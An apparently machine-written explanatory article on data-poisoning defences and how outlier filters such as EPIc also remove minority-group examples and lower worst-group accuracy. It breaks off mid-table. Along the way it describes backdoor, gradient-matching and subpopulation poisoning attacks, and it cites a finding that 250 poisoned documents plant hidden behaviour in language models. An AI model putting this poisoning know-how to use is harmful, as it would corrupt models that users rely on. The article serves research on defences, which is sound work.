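# Data-poisoning defences and worst-group accuracy: why removing outliers can remove minority examples

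## Poisoned data, outlier filters and accuracy on the worst-served group

In a data-poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model makes errors the attacker has chosen. These examples are called *poisons*. Many defences try to find poisons by looking for unusual examples. One such defence, a *poison filter*, scores every training example by how unusual it is and removes those with the highest scores.

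Clean data also contain rare examples, such as photographs of seabirds in forests or records of patients with an uncommon condition. An outlier filter can score these as high as poisoned examples. If it removes most of them, the model may get worse at those cases while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

Most of the evidence on poisoning comes from laboratories, but the US standards institute NIST (2025) lists a few cases outside research, including attackers who sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. It dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. An attack can need very few poisoned examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents planted a hidden behaviour in language models of every size tested, from 600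 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

### Training on average loss

A classifier maps an input *x*, such as a photograph, to a label *y*. Its behaviour depends on a set of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, and a loss function ℓ measures how badly it does on a single example. Standard training, also known as empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over all *n* training examples:

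$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Suppose the examples fall into groups, and group *g* has $n_g$ members with average loss $L_g$. The quantity to minimise is then

$$\sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g$$

so a group that supplies 1% of the examples carries 1% of the weight. Training can leave such a group badly served and still reach a very good average.

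The same formula helps explain why a small number of poisoned examples can work. An attacker only needs to add them where there is little or no honest data, because the model can fit them there with almost no increase in its loss on other examples.

### Backdoors, targeted attacks and attacks on a subpopulation

A *backdoor* is a behaviour that stays hidden until the input carries a chosen trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a US street sign classifier to label stop signs as speed limits whenever they bore a special sticker, and otherwise to work normally. In an ordinary version of the attack, the poisons are images with the trigger added and the wrong label. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a white square of 25 by 25 pixels as the trigger, placed near the bottom right corner of bird and face photographs. The trigger can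 also be a natural property of the input, such as membership of some rare type, so that the attacker adds no mark.

In a *targeted* attack, the attacker tries to make the model get wrong particular test inputs chosen in advance. An attacker who controls the labels can do this by inserting mislabelled copies of those inputs, so researchers mostly study the harder case in which the labels stay correct. One method, gradient matching, slightly alters correctly labelled images so that training on them moves the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would.

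Poisoning attacks can harm minority groups, as can the defences against them. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack that falls between targeting a few inputs and degrading the whole model. It targets a set of similar inputs, such as people who share certain recorded features. The attacker can flip the labels of examples from that set and add them to the training data. In one test, adding 126 points raised the error on one subpopulation of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, to 74%, while accuracy elsewhere stayed about the same. The attacker changes nothing once the model is in use, and the errors extend to members of the group the attacker has never seen.

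The *attack success rate* is the share of the attacker's intended errors that the trained model makes, and its calculation depends on the attack. For a backdoor, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues count the test inputs that the model classifies correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it. For a targeted attack, they count misclassified targets. For a subpopulation attack, they use the relative drop in the group's accuracy compared with an unpoisoned model. This figure can be slightly negative if a defence improves accuracy on the group.

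### Groups, and two image benchmarks

Experiments on small groups usually define a group by class plus one other attribute. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues call a group a minority if it is much smaller than the average group in the dataset. *Worst-group accuracy* is the test accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst:

$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g} \; \text{Acc}_g$$

The *elimination rate* of a group is the share of its training examples that a filter removes. A filter can have a low elimination rate over the whole dataset but a very high one for a single group, which is visible only when removals are counted by group.

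Two datasets appear again and again in this work. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of landbirds have land, so the background is a tempting shortcut that fails for the remaining 5%. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task that Sagawa and colleagues set is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the second attribute is whether the person is a man or a woman. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives the number of images in every group:

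| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Man, not blond | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
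| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

The training sets hold 4,795 images for Waterbirds and 162,770 for CelebA.

Small groups do badly even with no attacker and no filter. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network to minimise average loss, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The network classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, but what it learned from the 56 birds in the smallest Waterbirds group did not carry over well to new ones. This matters for any defence that deletes data, because such small groups have few examples to lose.

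The Waterbirds test set deliberately contains as many waterbirds on land as on water, so Sagawa and colleagues reweight the groups to their training shares when they report an average. CelebA has only 180 blond men in its test set. At an accuracy near 41%, sampling alone gives a standard error of almost four percentage points, so a difference of two or three points between methods means little. Researchers have also found mistakes in the Waterbirds labels. Both datasets are still in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), for example, reports worst-group accuracy on both and on a corrected version of Waterbirds.

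### Training without pooling the data

So far one party has held all the examples and could inspect them. In *federated learning* nobody does. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed the arrangement for phones, whose owners may not want to hand over their photographs or messages. Each participant, or *client*, keeps its own data. Training goes in rounds:

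1. A server sends the current shared model to a random selection of clients.
2. Each selected client trains that model for a while on its own examples.
3. The client sends back the resulting change in the parameters, its *update*, and none of its data.
4. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, and the next round starts.

The plain way to combine them is federated averaging, or FedAvg. If client *k* has $n_k$ examples, the clients in the round have *n* between them, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the model that client *k* has after its local training in round *t*, the new shared model is

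$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

The weights have the same form as the group weights in ordinary training. A small clinic or a light user of an app gets little weight, though that weight is fixed and predictable.

A client's data come from one user or institution, so they seldom resemble the data of the whole population. McMahan and colleagues included such *heterogeneous* (or non-IID) data in their definition of the problem. They left clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work, and FedAvg alone does not protect against them. If 100 clients hold equal numbers of examples, each client's update has a weight of 0.01, so a client that multiplies its update by 100 can apply its full intended change to the shared model.

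A client that may send arbitrary or malicious updates is called a *Byzantine* client. The usual defence is a *robust aggregation rule*, which combines updates in a way that limits the influence of unusual ones. According to NIST, most such rules try to identify the malicious updates and exclude them. Krum, for example, keeps the one update that lies closest to its neighbours. The server has to do this without seeing any training examples, so it has less information than someone who filters a pooled dataset.

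### One heuristic for poisons and for rare examples

The idea behind filtering is older than the concern about minorities. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied defenders who first delete outliers and then train on what is left. Their sphere defence computes the centre $\mu_y$ of each class and keeps an example only if

$$\lVert x - \mu_y \rVert_2 \le r_y$$

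where the defender sets the radius $r_y$. Their slab defence measures the distance only along the line between the two class centres. Against an idealised defender who knows the true centres, none of their attacks pushed the error above 4% on two image tasks, even with poisons equal to 30% of the clean data. On film reviews, poisons equal to 3% were enough to raise the error from 12% to 23%.

To derive their guarantees, Steinhardt and colleagues assumed that outliers in the clean data have little effect on the model. In one step, they replace the filtered clean data with all of the clean data, and they note that this is safe only if the filter does not remove important points. The assumption seems reasonable for average error on a task with two large classes, but it can fail completely for a group that makes up 1% of the data, with almost no visible effect on the average.

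Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, set out why a defender would remove anomalies at all. Poisons that closely resemble clean data should not change the model much, so an effective attacker has to use something different. They tested five scores:

- distance from the class centre;
- distance along the line between the class centres;
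- loss under a model trained on all the data;
- the part of an example that lies outside the data's main directions of variation;
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

A defender might, for example, discard the 5% of each class with the highest outlier scores. In the Waterbirds dataset, the waterbird class has 1,113 training images, so this filter would discard about 56 of them. Only 56 images in the class show waterbirds on land, so the filter could remove that whole group.

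Whether it would do so depends on how those 56 images score, and there are reasons to expect high scores. A network that has learned the background shortcut will mistake a waterbird in a forest for a landbird, so the loss on that image is high. The image's position in *feature space*, the network's internal description of it, is probably closer to the landbirds than to the other waterbirds. Its *gradient*, the direction in which training on it would move the parameters, also differs from those of most other waterbirds. EPIc, a newer filter, looks for examples with isolated gradients. In federated learning, the equivalent is a client with rare data, whose update points in a different direction from the other clients' updates.

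A poison can have all the same properties as a genuine minority example. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues made their backdoor poisons for Waterbirds by labelling landbirds on land as "waterbird". These poisons have the same label and the same kind of background as genuine waterbirds on land. The poisons make up 1.0% of the training set, and the genuine examples make up 1.2%. Some of this overlap comes from the design of the experiment, which assumes the attacker knows which groups are easiest to learn. An attacker without this knowledge might produce poisons that are easier to tell apart from genuine examples.

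Theory gives a more general reason to expect outlier filters to remove useful minority examples. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Feldman considered datasets with a long tail of rare subpopulations, many of which contribute a single example. Memorising that example is likely to raise accuracy on the entire subpopulation if the subpopulation is merely uncommon, but brings no real benefit if similar cases will hardly ever recur. One example is not enough to tell how often they will. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang measured the effect in trained networks. The networks memorised outliers and mislabelled images, but also atypical images that clearly helped with similar ones in the test set. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that minority examples are more prone to memorisation and that its filter removes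 them more often.

The heuristic can also fail by missing poisons. Koh and colleagues placed their poisons close together, so that each had near neighbours and a distance-based filter would treat them as normal. Despite the filters, poisons equal to 3% of the clean data raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. Because attackers can coordinate like this and the people behind honest rare examples can't, a filter may well delete the minority examples and keep the poisons.

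Some defences make the opposite assumption, that poisons are unusually easy to fit, and Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these defences to spare small groups. They add that the assumption suits attacks that use many poisons. When there are only a few, they are hard to learn, much like minority examples.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the measures relate. A training set has 10,000 examples: 9,780 common ones, 120 from a minority group and 100 poisoned ones. A filter removes 2% of the common examples, 90% of the minority ones and 95% of the poisoned ones.

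| | Before | Elimination rate | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,780 | 2% | 196 | 9,584 |
| Minority | 120 | 90% | 108 | 12 |
| Poisons | 100 | 95% | 95 | 5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 4% | 399 | 9,601 |

This filter removes nearly all the poisoned examples and only about 3% of the legitimate data, which is good by the usual standards. But it removes more minority examples than poisoned ones, and the minority's share of the training set falls from 1.2% to about 0.12%.

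Now suppose that accuracy on the minority drops by 20 points as a result, from 60% to 40%, and that accuracy on common examples stays at 97%. In a test set with the same mix of legitimate examples, the minority makes up 120 of every 9,900. Overall accuracy therefore falls by

$$20 \times \frac{120}{9{,}900} \approx 0.24 \text{ points}$$

or from about 96.6% to 96.3%. A defender who repeated the training with a different random seed might see a change of that size anyway. Worst-group accuracy falls by the full 20 points, but to compute it the defender needs to know which test examples belong to the minority, and in many real datasets nobody has recorded that.

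The 20-point drop is an assumption of the example and does not follow from the 90% elimination rate. If the common examples already contain most of what the model needs to recognise the minority, losing 108 images may do little damage. But if the model learns a shortcut from them that is wrong for the minority, as it does from the backgrounds in Waterbirds, the 12 remaining images may be the only evidence against it.

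## EPIc on bird and face images: a filter that removes isolated gradients

EPIc (Effective Poison Identification) is a poison filter that runs during training. It finds examples whose gradients are unlike those of the rest of their class, deletes them, lets training continue for a while and then searches again. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman designed it mainly against targeted attacks that keep the labels correct and alter each image too slightly for a person to notice (*Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, 2022).

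Such attacks, gradient matching among them, need the average gradient of the poisons to match that of the mislabelled target:

$$g_{\text{target}} \approx \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j$$

where *m* is the number of poisons, $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on poison *j*, and $g_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient on the target image with the label that the attacker wants. Few images can meet this demand. Yang and colleagues took sets of 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and searched for the smallest subset that still made the attack succeed. When the network trained from scratch, 8% of the poisons were enough. When the defender retrained only the last layer, the figure was around 90%, because the attacker then has a much shorter gradient to imitate.

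The gradients of effective poisons become isolated. Each poison starts from a different photograph, and during training its gradient moves towards that of a target in another class. This takes it away from the gradients of its own class without bringing it close to those of the other effective poisons. Ineffective poisons stay in larger clusters.

### How the filter finds them

EPIc runs as follows:

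1. Train the network on all the data for a warm-up period. For training from scratch, the designers used 10 to 30 epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training set.
2. For every example, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the last layer. This short vector stands in for the full gradient, which has millions of entries.
3. Within each class, choose a fixed number of *medoids*: actual examples that together lie as close as possible to all the others.
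4. Assign every example to its nearest medoid.
5. Delete each medoid that has attracted no example besides itself.
6. Train for a few more epochs on what is left, then go back to step 2.

Step 3 looks for the set *S* of at most *k* examples that solves

$$\min_{|S| \le k} \; \sum_{i} \min_{j \in S} \lVert g_i - g_j \rVert_2$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of example *i*. Finding the exact answer is intractable, so EPIc adds medoids one at a time, each time taking the example that reduces the sum most. The first choices tend to fall in crowded regions. After that, the largest remaining distances belong to examples with no close neighbours, and the only way to remove such a distance is to make the isolated example a medoid. Step 5 then deletes it.

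The defender decides how many medoids to use, and more medoids mean more deletions. On CIFAR-10, with 200 epochs of training from scratch, the gradient matching attack succeeded 45% of the time against an undefended network. With medoids equal to 10%, 20% and 30% of the data, its success rate fell to 2.3%, 1.0% and 0.7%. Overall accuracy also fell, from 94.95% to 92.5%, 89.7% and 87.1%. When the defender retrained only the last layer of an existing network, the filter cut the success rate of another attack, Bullseye Polytope, from 86% to 1% with no loss of accuracy.

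Yang and colleagues do not break these accuracy figures down, so they don't show which kinds of image the network got worse at. Their theoretical guarantee has the same gap. Under a condition on the shape of the loss, they prove that the loss $L_t$ after *t* training steps satisfies

$$L_t \le L_0\,(1-\eta\mu)^t + \frac{\rho\,(2G-\rho)}{2\mu}$$

where η is the learning rate, μ a constant from that condition, *G* a ceiling on the size of the gradient and ρ the largest change that the deletions make to it. If ρ is small, the loss falls almost as it would on the full data. But $L_t$ is the loss summed over the whole training set, and the theorem puts no separate limit on the loss of a small group.

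### With two classes, isolation depends on confidence

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, whereas the Waterbirds and CelebA tasks have two, and this changes what EPIc measures. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the gradient of an example in class *y* is

$$g_i = (1 - p_i)\,(w_{\text{other}} - w_y)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the example's recorded label, and $w_y$ and $w_{\text{other}}$ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. The second factor is the same for every example in the class. The distance between two examples is therefore

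$$\lVert g_i - g_j \rVert = |p_i - p_j| \cdot \lVert w_{\text{other}} - w_y \rVert$$

and all the examples of a class sit on a single line, ordered by how confident the network is in their labels.

Yang and colleagues stress that effective poisons are not simply the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence. On CIFAR-10, deleting examples by either score removed more clean images than EPIc did and left effective poisons in the training set. With ten classes, two examples can have the same loss but very different gradients, depending on which wrong class gets the most probability. With two classes there is only one wrong class, so EPIc compares examples by confidence alone. It still differs from a plain loss filter because it deletes examples with *unusual* confidence and can keep a cluster of low-confidence ones.

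In an invented example, a class has seven images, and the network gives their labels probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. The first four are common images, the next two come from a minority group, and the last is a poison. With four medoids, the greedy procedure picks 0.96, then 0.35, then 0.10 and 0.60 in either order. The other common images join the cluster around 0.96. Each of the other three medoids is alone in its cluster, so EPIc deletes the poison and both minority images.

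EPIc can therefore keep rare examples. If the network gave every waterbird on land a probability of 0.35, those images would form a cluster and EPIc would keep them. The groups at risk are those the network has only partly learned, because their members are scattered along a part of the line that most common examples have already left. This follows from the algebra for a standard two-class network. It could explain the results below, but those experiments did not test it.

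Another possible cause is that the pseudocode gives every class the same number of medoids, regardless of class size. This makes no difference on CIFAR-10, where the classes are equal in size. On Waterbirds, setting the number of medoids to 10% of the data would give each class about 240, which is 6.5% of the landbirds and 21.6% of the waterbirds. The waterbird clusters would therefore be much smaller, and more of them would contain a single image. In both Waterbirds and CelebA, the rarest group belongs to the smaller class. The published code may instead allocate medoids in proportion to class size, which would avoid this problem.

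### Which images EPIc removed

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues presented a test of EPIc on data with known minority groups at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They took ResNet-18, a fairly small image network already trained on the large photo collection ImageNet, and trained it further on all of Waterbirds and on a random 10% of CelebA. The CelebA sample had about 16,300 images, including about 140 of blond men. On Waterbirds they tried a backdoor and gradient matching, each with 1% poisons, and a subpopulation attack with 2%. On the CelebA sample they tried only the backdoor. They ran each experiment three times.

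They then tracked each group's elimination rate across rounds of EPIc. In all four settings, the rates for the poisons and for the rarest group (waterbirds on land, or blond men) rise close together. By the time EPIc has eliminated nearly 100% of the poisons, it has also eliminated most of the rarest group. The common groups lose a far smaller share. Landbirds on water, the second-rarest group in Waterbirds, fall in between.

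Stopping early does not solve the problem, because the curves for the poisons and the rarest group stay so close that an early stop keeps poisons along with minority images. This happened in the paper's experiments combining EPIc with a method that gives rare examples extra weight.

According to the paper, EPIc removes images that are hard to learn. The landbirds on water fit this explanation, since there are 184 images of them, more than three times as many as of waterbirds on land. But they also fit the explanation from unequal classes, because landbirds are the larger class. The common waterbirds would help to separate the two explanations, since they are easy to learn but belong to the smaller class. However, the plots merge them with the common landbirds into a single curve.

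All three attacks also produce poisons that resemble the rarest group. For the backdoor and the subpopulation attack, the poisons were images from common groups, labelled with the rarest group's class. For gradient matching, they were altered images from the rarest group itself. On Waterbirds, 1% of the training set is 48 images, and the rarest group has only 56. If the altered images replaced the originals, about eight clean ones were left, and EPIc probably treated them much like the altered ones. An attacker who started from other images might produce a wider gap between the curves.

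### What the removals cost

To measure the harm, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared normal EPIc with two modified versions. One never deletes minority examples, and the other deletes them as early as possible. The figures below are percentages, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Data and attack | Worst group: minority never removed | Worst group: normal EPIc | Worst group: minority removed early | Overall accuracy, same order |
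|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0 ± 2.5 | 55.8 ± 6.0 | 50.7 ± 6.9 | 95.5, 95.0, 94.3 |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1 ± 3.0 | 55.3 ± 3.2 | 48.1 ± 7.3 | 94.6, 94.2, 93.9 |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2 ± 2.0 | 43.5 ± 7.8 | 44.3 ± 8.3 | 95.8, 94.6, 94.6 |
| CelebA 10% sample, backdoor | 54.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 1.1 | 93.9, 94.0, 93.7 |

On Waterbirds, normal EPIc's worst-group accuracy is 3.2 to 6.7 points lower than that of the version that spares the minority. On the CelebA sample, it is 14.3 points lower. The paper suggests that CelebA suffers more because it is the more complex dataset. The training schedule could also explain the difference. Training lasted at most 10 epochs on CelebA, against 40 on Waterbirds, so the CelebA warm-up must have been shorter than the 10 to 30 epochs used in the original EPIc experiments when training from scratch. When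 the filter starts earlier, the network has learned less about the minority. The paper's list of settings includes neither the length of the warm-up nor the number of medoids.

Overall accuracy barely reflects the harm to the worst group. On the CelebA sample, it rises by 0.1 points while the worst group's accuracy falls by 14. The Waterbirds average seems to weight each group by its share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues did. The test set has 642 waterbirds on land among 5,794 images, so a network that got only 50.2% of them right could score at most 94.5% on a plain average, but the reported figure is 95.8%. With the reweighting, waterbirds on land count for 1.2% of the average, so a fall in their accuracy from 59.0% to 50.7% lowers it by about 0.1 points.

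Even with the minority images removed early, the network classified about half of the waterbirds on land correctly under the backdoor and subpopulation attacks. It had started from ImageNet weights, and it could learn about waterbirds from the rest of the class. Early removal still lowered this accuracy by 8 to 11 points, a serious loss.

### How firm the differences are

There were only three runs, and some results varied widely between them. On Waterbirds, the difference between sparing the minority and running EPIc normally is 3.2 points for the backdoor attack, with a standard error of about 3.8 points, and around one and a half standard errors for the other two attacks. None of these three differences is convincing alone. The CelebA difference is about four and a half standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance even with so few runs.

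Under gradient matching, the order is partly reversed, with early deletion of the minority giving 44.3%, slightly better than normal EPIc at 43.5%. The difference is too small to be meaningful given spreads of about eight points, and if only eight or so clean images were affected, the two versions may have been doing nearly the same thing.

The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also ran the backdoor on Waterbirds with 0.5% and 2% poisons, where the differences were 3.6 and 0.3 points, and on larger parts of CelebA. In all nine comparisons, sparing the minority did better than running EPIc normally. If the deletions had no effect, this would happen by chance once in 512 times. The true odds are less extreme because the settings share many images, but it looks unlikely that the deletions had no effect in any setting.

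On CelebA the difference shrinks steadily as the dataset grows:

| Share of CelebA used | Minority never removed | Normal EPIc | Minority removed early | Difference between the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8 ± 3.2 | 40.5 ± 4.5 | 34.8 ± 1.1 | 14.3 |
| 20% | 52.3 ± 1.6 | 43.1 ± 5.5 | 32.3 ± 2.7 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 50.3 ± 1.9 | 46.4 ± 2.8 | 32.0 ± 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 45.9 ± 5.8 | 43.6 ± 3.0 | 37.7 ± 3.8 | 2.3 |

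The gap between normal EPIc and the version that spares the minority narrows with more data, mostly because the latter gets nine points worse. The paper does not explain why. Normal EPIc improves by only three points from the top row to the bottom. On the full dataset, the remaining gap of 2.3 points is well within the noise. A larger dataset may still give the minority some protection from the filter, since the same elimination rate would leave ten times as many blond men in the full dataset as in the 10% sample.

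The fall from 55% to 41% quoted in the abstract comes from the 10% sample, where the difference is greatest. The title of the 2023 workshop version, by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, said that group robustness and poisoning defences "Don't Mix". The conference title says more cautiously that they "may be at odds", which fits these numbers better.

### The missing undefended model

All these comparisons are between versions of EPIc, but a defender deciding whether to use the filter needs to compare normal EPIc with no filter. The version that spares the minority is a poor substitute for no filter, because it still deletes poisons and common images, which raises the minority's share of the training set. It may therefore do better on the worst group than an undefended network would, in which case the tables overstate how much the defence lowers worst-group accuracy.

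A filter may also do harm when the data contains no poison. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that many defences noticeably lower accuracy on clean inputs even without an attack.

Another experiment by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues allows a rough comparison for the full CelebA dataset. They trained undefended networks on data containing between 0.05% and 2% subpopulation poisons. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 41.1% to 47.2%, with a mean of 44.0%. Normal EPIc scored 43.6% on the full dataset, so there is no sign here that it lowered worst-group accuracy. The attack was different, but its success rate never exceeded 0.3%, so these networks should behave much like ones trained on clean data. The training settings may also have differed, which is a more serious problem for the comparison.

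The same paper has a table, captioned as CelebA, with figures of 68% and 70% without a defence. The accompanying text describes the table as results for MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, so it can't be used as a baseline for faces.

For Waterbirds, the undefended baseline has to come from other papers. Sagawa and colleagues' undefended network reached 60.0% on the worst group, which would mean that normal EPIc lowered accuracy by four or five points under the backdoor and subpopulation attacks. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) lists 39.47%, which would mean that EPIc improved accuracy. For CelebA it lists 58.41%, against 41.1% from Sagawa and colleagues. Both of the 2021 figures are within about half a point of 100 minus the earlier result, so the table may well give error rates labelled as accuracy, in which case the two papers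 agree closely.

Even then, the comparison is loose. Pham and colleagues trained to convergence and averaged over the last ten epochs, whereas the EPIc results come from whichever checkpoint did best on the worst group in validation data. Choosing a checkpoint that way requires group labels and tends to make the result look better. Network size also matters. On Waterbirds, Pham and colleagues found that replacing a pre-trained ResNet-18 with the much deeper ResNet-152 cut worst-group error by about 18%. For the 10% sample of CelebA, where EPIc seems to do the most damage, there is no figure for a model trained without a defence.

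The missing baseline also makes it hard to say what the defence achieved. Attack success under EPIc was 0.5% or less for every backdoor and subpopulation attack, which the authors take as a sign that the filter works. But some of these attacks were weak to begin with. With no filter, the backdoor poisons left in the training data at their normal weight, and extra weight given only to legitimate examples, the backdoor succeeded 0.5% of the time on Waterbirds and 0.3% on CelebA. Gradient matching succeeded 13.3% of the time in all three versions of EPIc. With five targets per run, that is two successes in fifteen attempts, and without an undefended run there is no way to tell whether the filter prevented any others.

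## Other defences for centrally held data

EPIc is probably not the only defence that harms small groups. In *Benchmarking the Effect of Poisoning Defenses on the Security and Bias*, Baracaldo, Eykholt and colleagues (2022) tested several poisoning defences for security and for how evenly the trained model served different subpopulations. They concluded that many of these defences trade fair decisions for robustness, though others may avoid the problem. They recommend a fairness measure as a standard part of any evaluation.

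Their 2022 text calls the fairness measure new, while the 2023 version describes it as an adaptation of an existing one. It is probably the measure in Armory's *Poisoning* (2022), part of the documentation for a toolkit that tests attacks and defences. Armory credits the measure to the poisoning group of GARD, a US defence research programme. It works without any record of who belongs to which group:

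1. A separate network, which is not the one under test, turns every example into a vector of activations.
2. Each example gets a *silhouette score*, which in its usual form compares the distance to its own class with the distance to the nearest other class.
3. The scores split each class *C* into $C_1$, whose scores lie in a normal range, and $C_2$, the outliers.
4. The evaluator compares how the defence treats the two parts.

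If $f$ counts the examples that a filter removes, then

$$\text{Filter Bias}(C) = \frac{f(C_1)}{|C_1|} - \frac{f(C_2)}{|C_2|}$$

This is the difference between two elimination rates. A filter that removed 2% of the common examples and 90% of the minority examples would score −0.88, and one that removed both at the same rate would score 0. *Model Bias* is calculated the same way, but with the rates of correctly classified examples instead of removed ones.

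The measure uses a network to identify unusual examples and counts those as the minority, so a filter that removes unusual examples is likely to score badly almost by definition. These outliers may also have little to do with any group that people care about, such as blond men. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator excludes the poisons from both counts, since a filter is supposed to remove them.

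Armory also reports the *p*-value of a chi-squared test and treats a higher value as less bias. However, the *p*-value depends on the size of the dataset as well as the size of the bias. If a filter removed 1.0% of one group of 30,000 examples and 1.3% of another group of the same size, the *p*-value would be about 0.0006 despite the small difference.

Armory's *Scenarios* lists five baseline defences against poisoning. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for suspicious examples in a network's features. DP-InstaHide blends training images and adds noise. The other two are controls, a filter that removes examples at random and a perfect filter that is given the identity of every poison. Controls like these would have helped with EPIc, because the random filter shows what a group loses just from having a smaller dataset.

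### Filters that look at features

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that backdoor poisons leave a trace in the covariance of a network's features. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisons could make a network misclassify more than 90% of the test images that carried the trigger. A filter based on the covariance trace found many of the poisons, and often all of them.

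It handles each class separately. It subtracts the class mean μ from every feature vector $h_i$, finds the direction *v* in which the vectors vary most, and computes the score

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \mu)^\top v\big)^2$$

The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples and trains again.

This could remove minority examples. Suppose a share ε of a class differs from the rest by a shift Δ in feature space. The shift adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ to the variance along Δ. If that makes Δ the direction of greatest variance, a typical member of the small group scores $(1-\varepsilon)^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ and a typical member of the large group scores $\varepsilon^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$. At ε = 5%, the first score is 361 times the second.

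Waterbirds on land make up 5% of the waterbird class, and the calculation works the same way whether or not an attacker created the small group. If waterbirds of different species differ more from each other than waterbirds on land differ from waterbirds on water, the filter will use another direction and mostly miss the group.

Activation clustering splits each class into clusters by the network's activations and flags any cluster that seems to consist of poisons, for instance because it is unusually small. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran a similar procedure on Waterbirds while testing a method meant to help minority groups. Deleting the smallest cluster would have removed 98.5% of the backdoor poisons and 93.4% of the waterbirds on land, but only 12.5% of the common images.

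Selecting examples by their features may still be safer than selecting them by their behaviour during training. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied training on a selected part of the data to save effort, with no attacker involved. Across ten benchmarks, selection by features was less likely to worsen the dataset's bias than selection by how the network learned each example. EPIc resembles the riskier kind because it recomputes its gradients as training proceeds.

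Dharmasiri and colleagues also found that selecting difficult examples with less bias did not reliably improve the model's performance on small groups. A low elimination rate for the minority therefore does not guarantee good worst-group accuracy.

### A privacy filter on coloured digits

An experiment from August 2026 measured the rates at which a filter removes examples from minority groups of several known sizes. In *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, Modi, Balaji and colleagues designed the filter to protect privacy rather than to defend against poisoning. The filter makes it harder to tell from a trained model whether a particular record was in the training data.

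At intervals during training, the filter scores examples and drops the highest-scoring ones. The score can be the size of an example's gradient, or how strongly the network prefers another label to the recorded one. The filter can rank examples within each class to protect classes whose gradients are generally large, but this doesn't protect a small group within a class.

Each score depends only on the example and the current model, whereas spectral signatures needs the covariance of a whole class. Modi and colleagues say that older filters like this fail when poisons make up less than about 1% of the data, while theirs can react to a single example. They planted 500 randomly mislabelled images in CIFAR-10, and the filter removed about 75% of them. Test accuracy was 70.4% with the filter and 70.8% without. The filter might therefore catch crude poisons with flipped labels, but removing mislabelled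 images doesn't show that it would stop an attack.

For the test on minority groups they used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the task is to tell even from odd. Most even digits are red and most odd digits are blue, so colour is a shortcut, as the background is in Waterbirds. They varied the share of digits with the usual colour and recorded what percentage of each group the filter removed:

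| Share with the usual colour | Even, usual (red) | Even, rare (blue) | Odd, usual (blue) | Odd, rare (red) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.2 | 100.0 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
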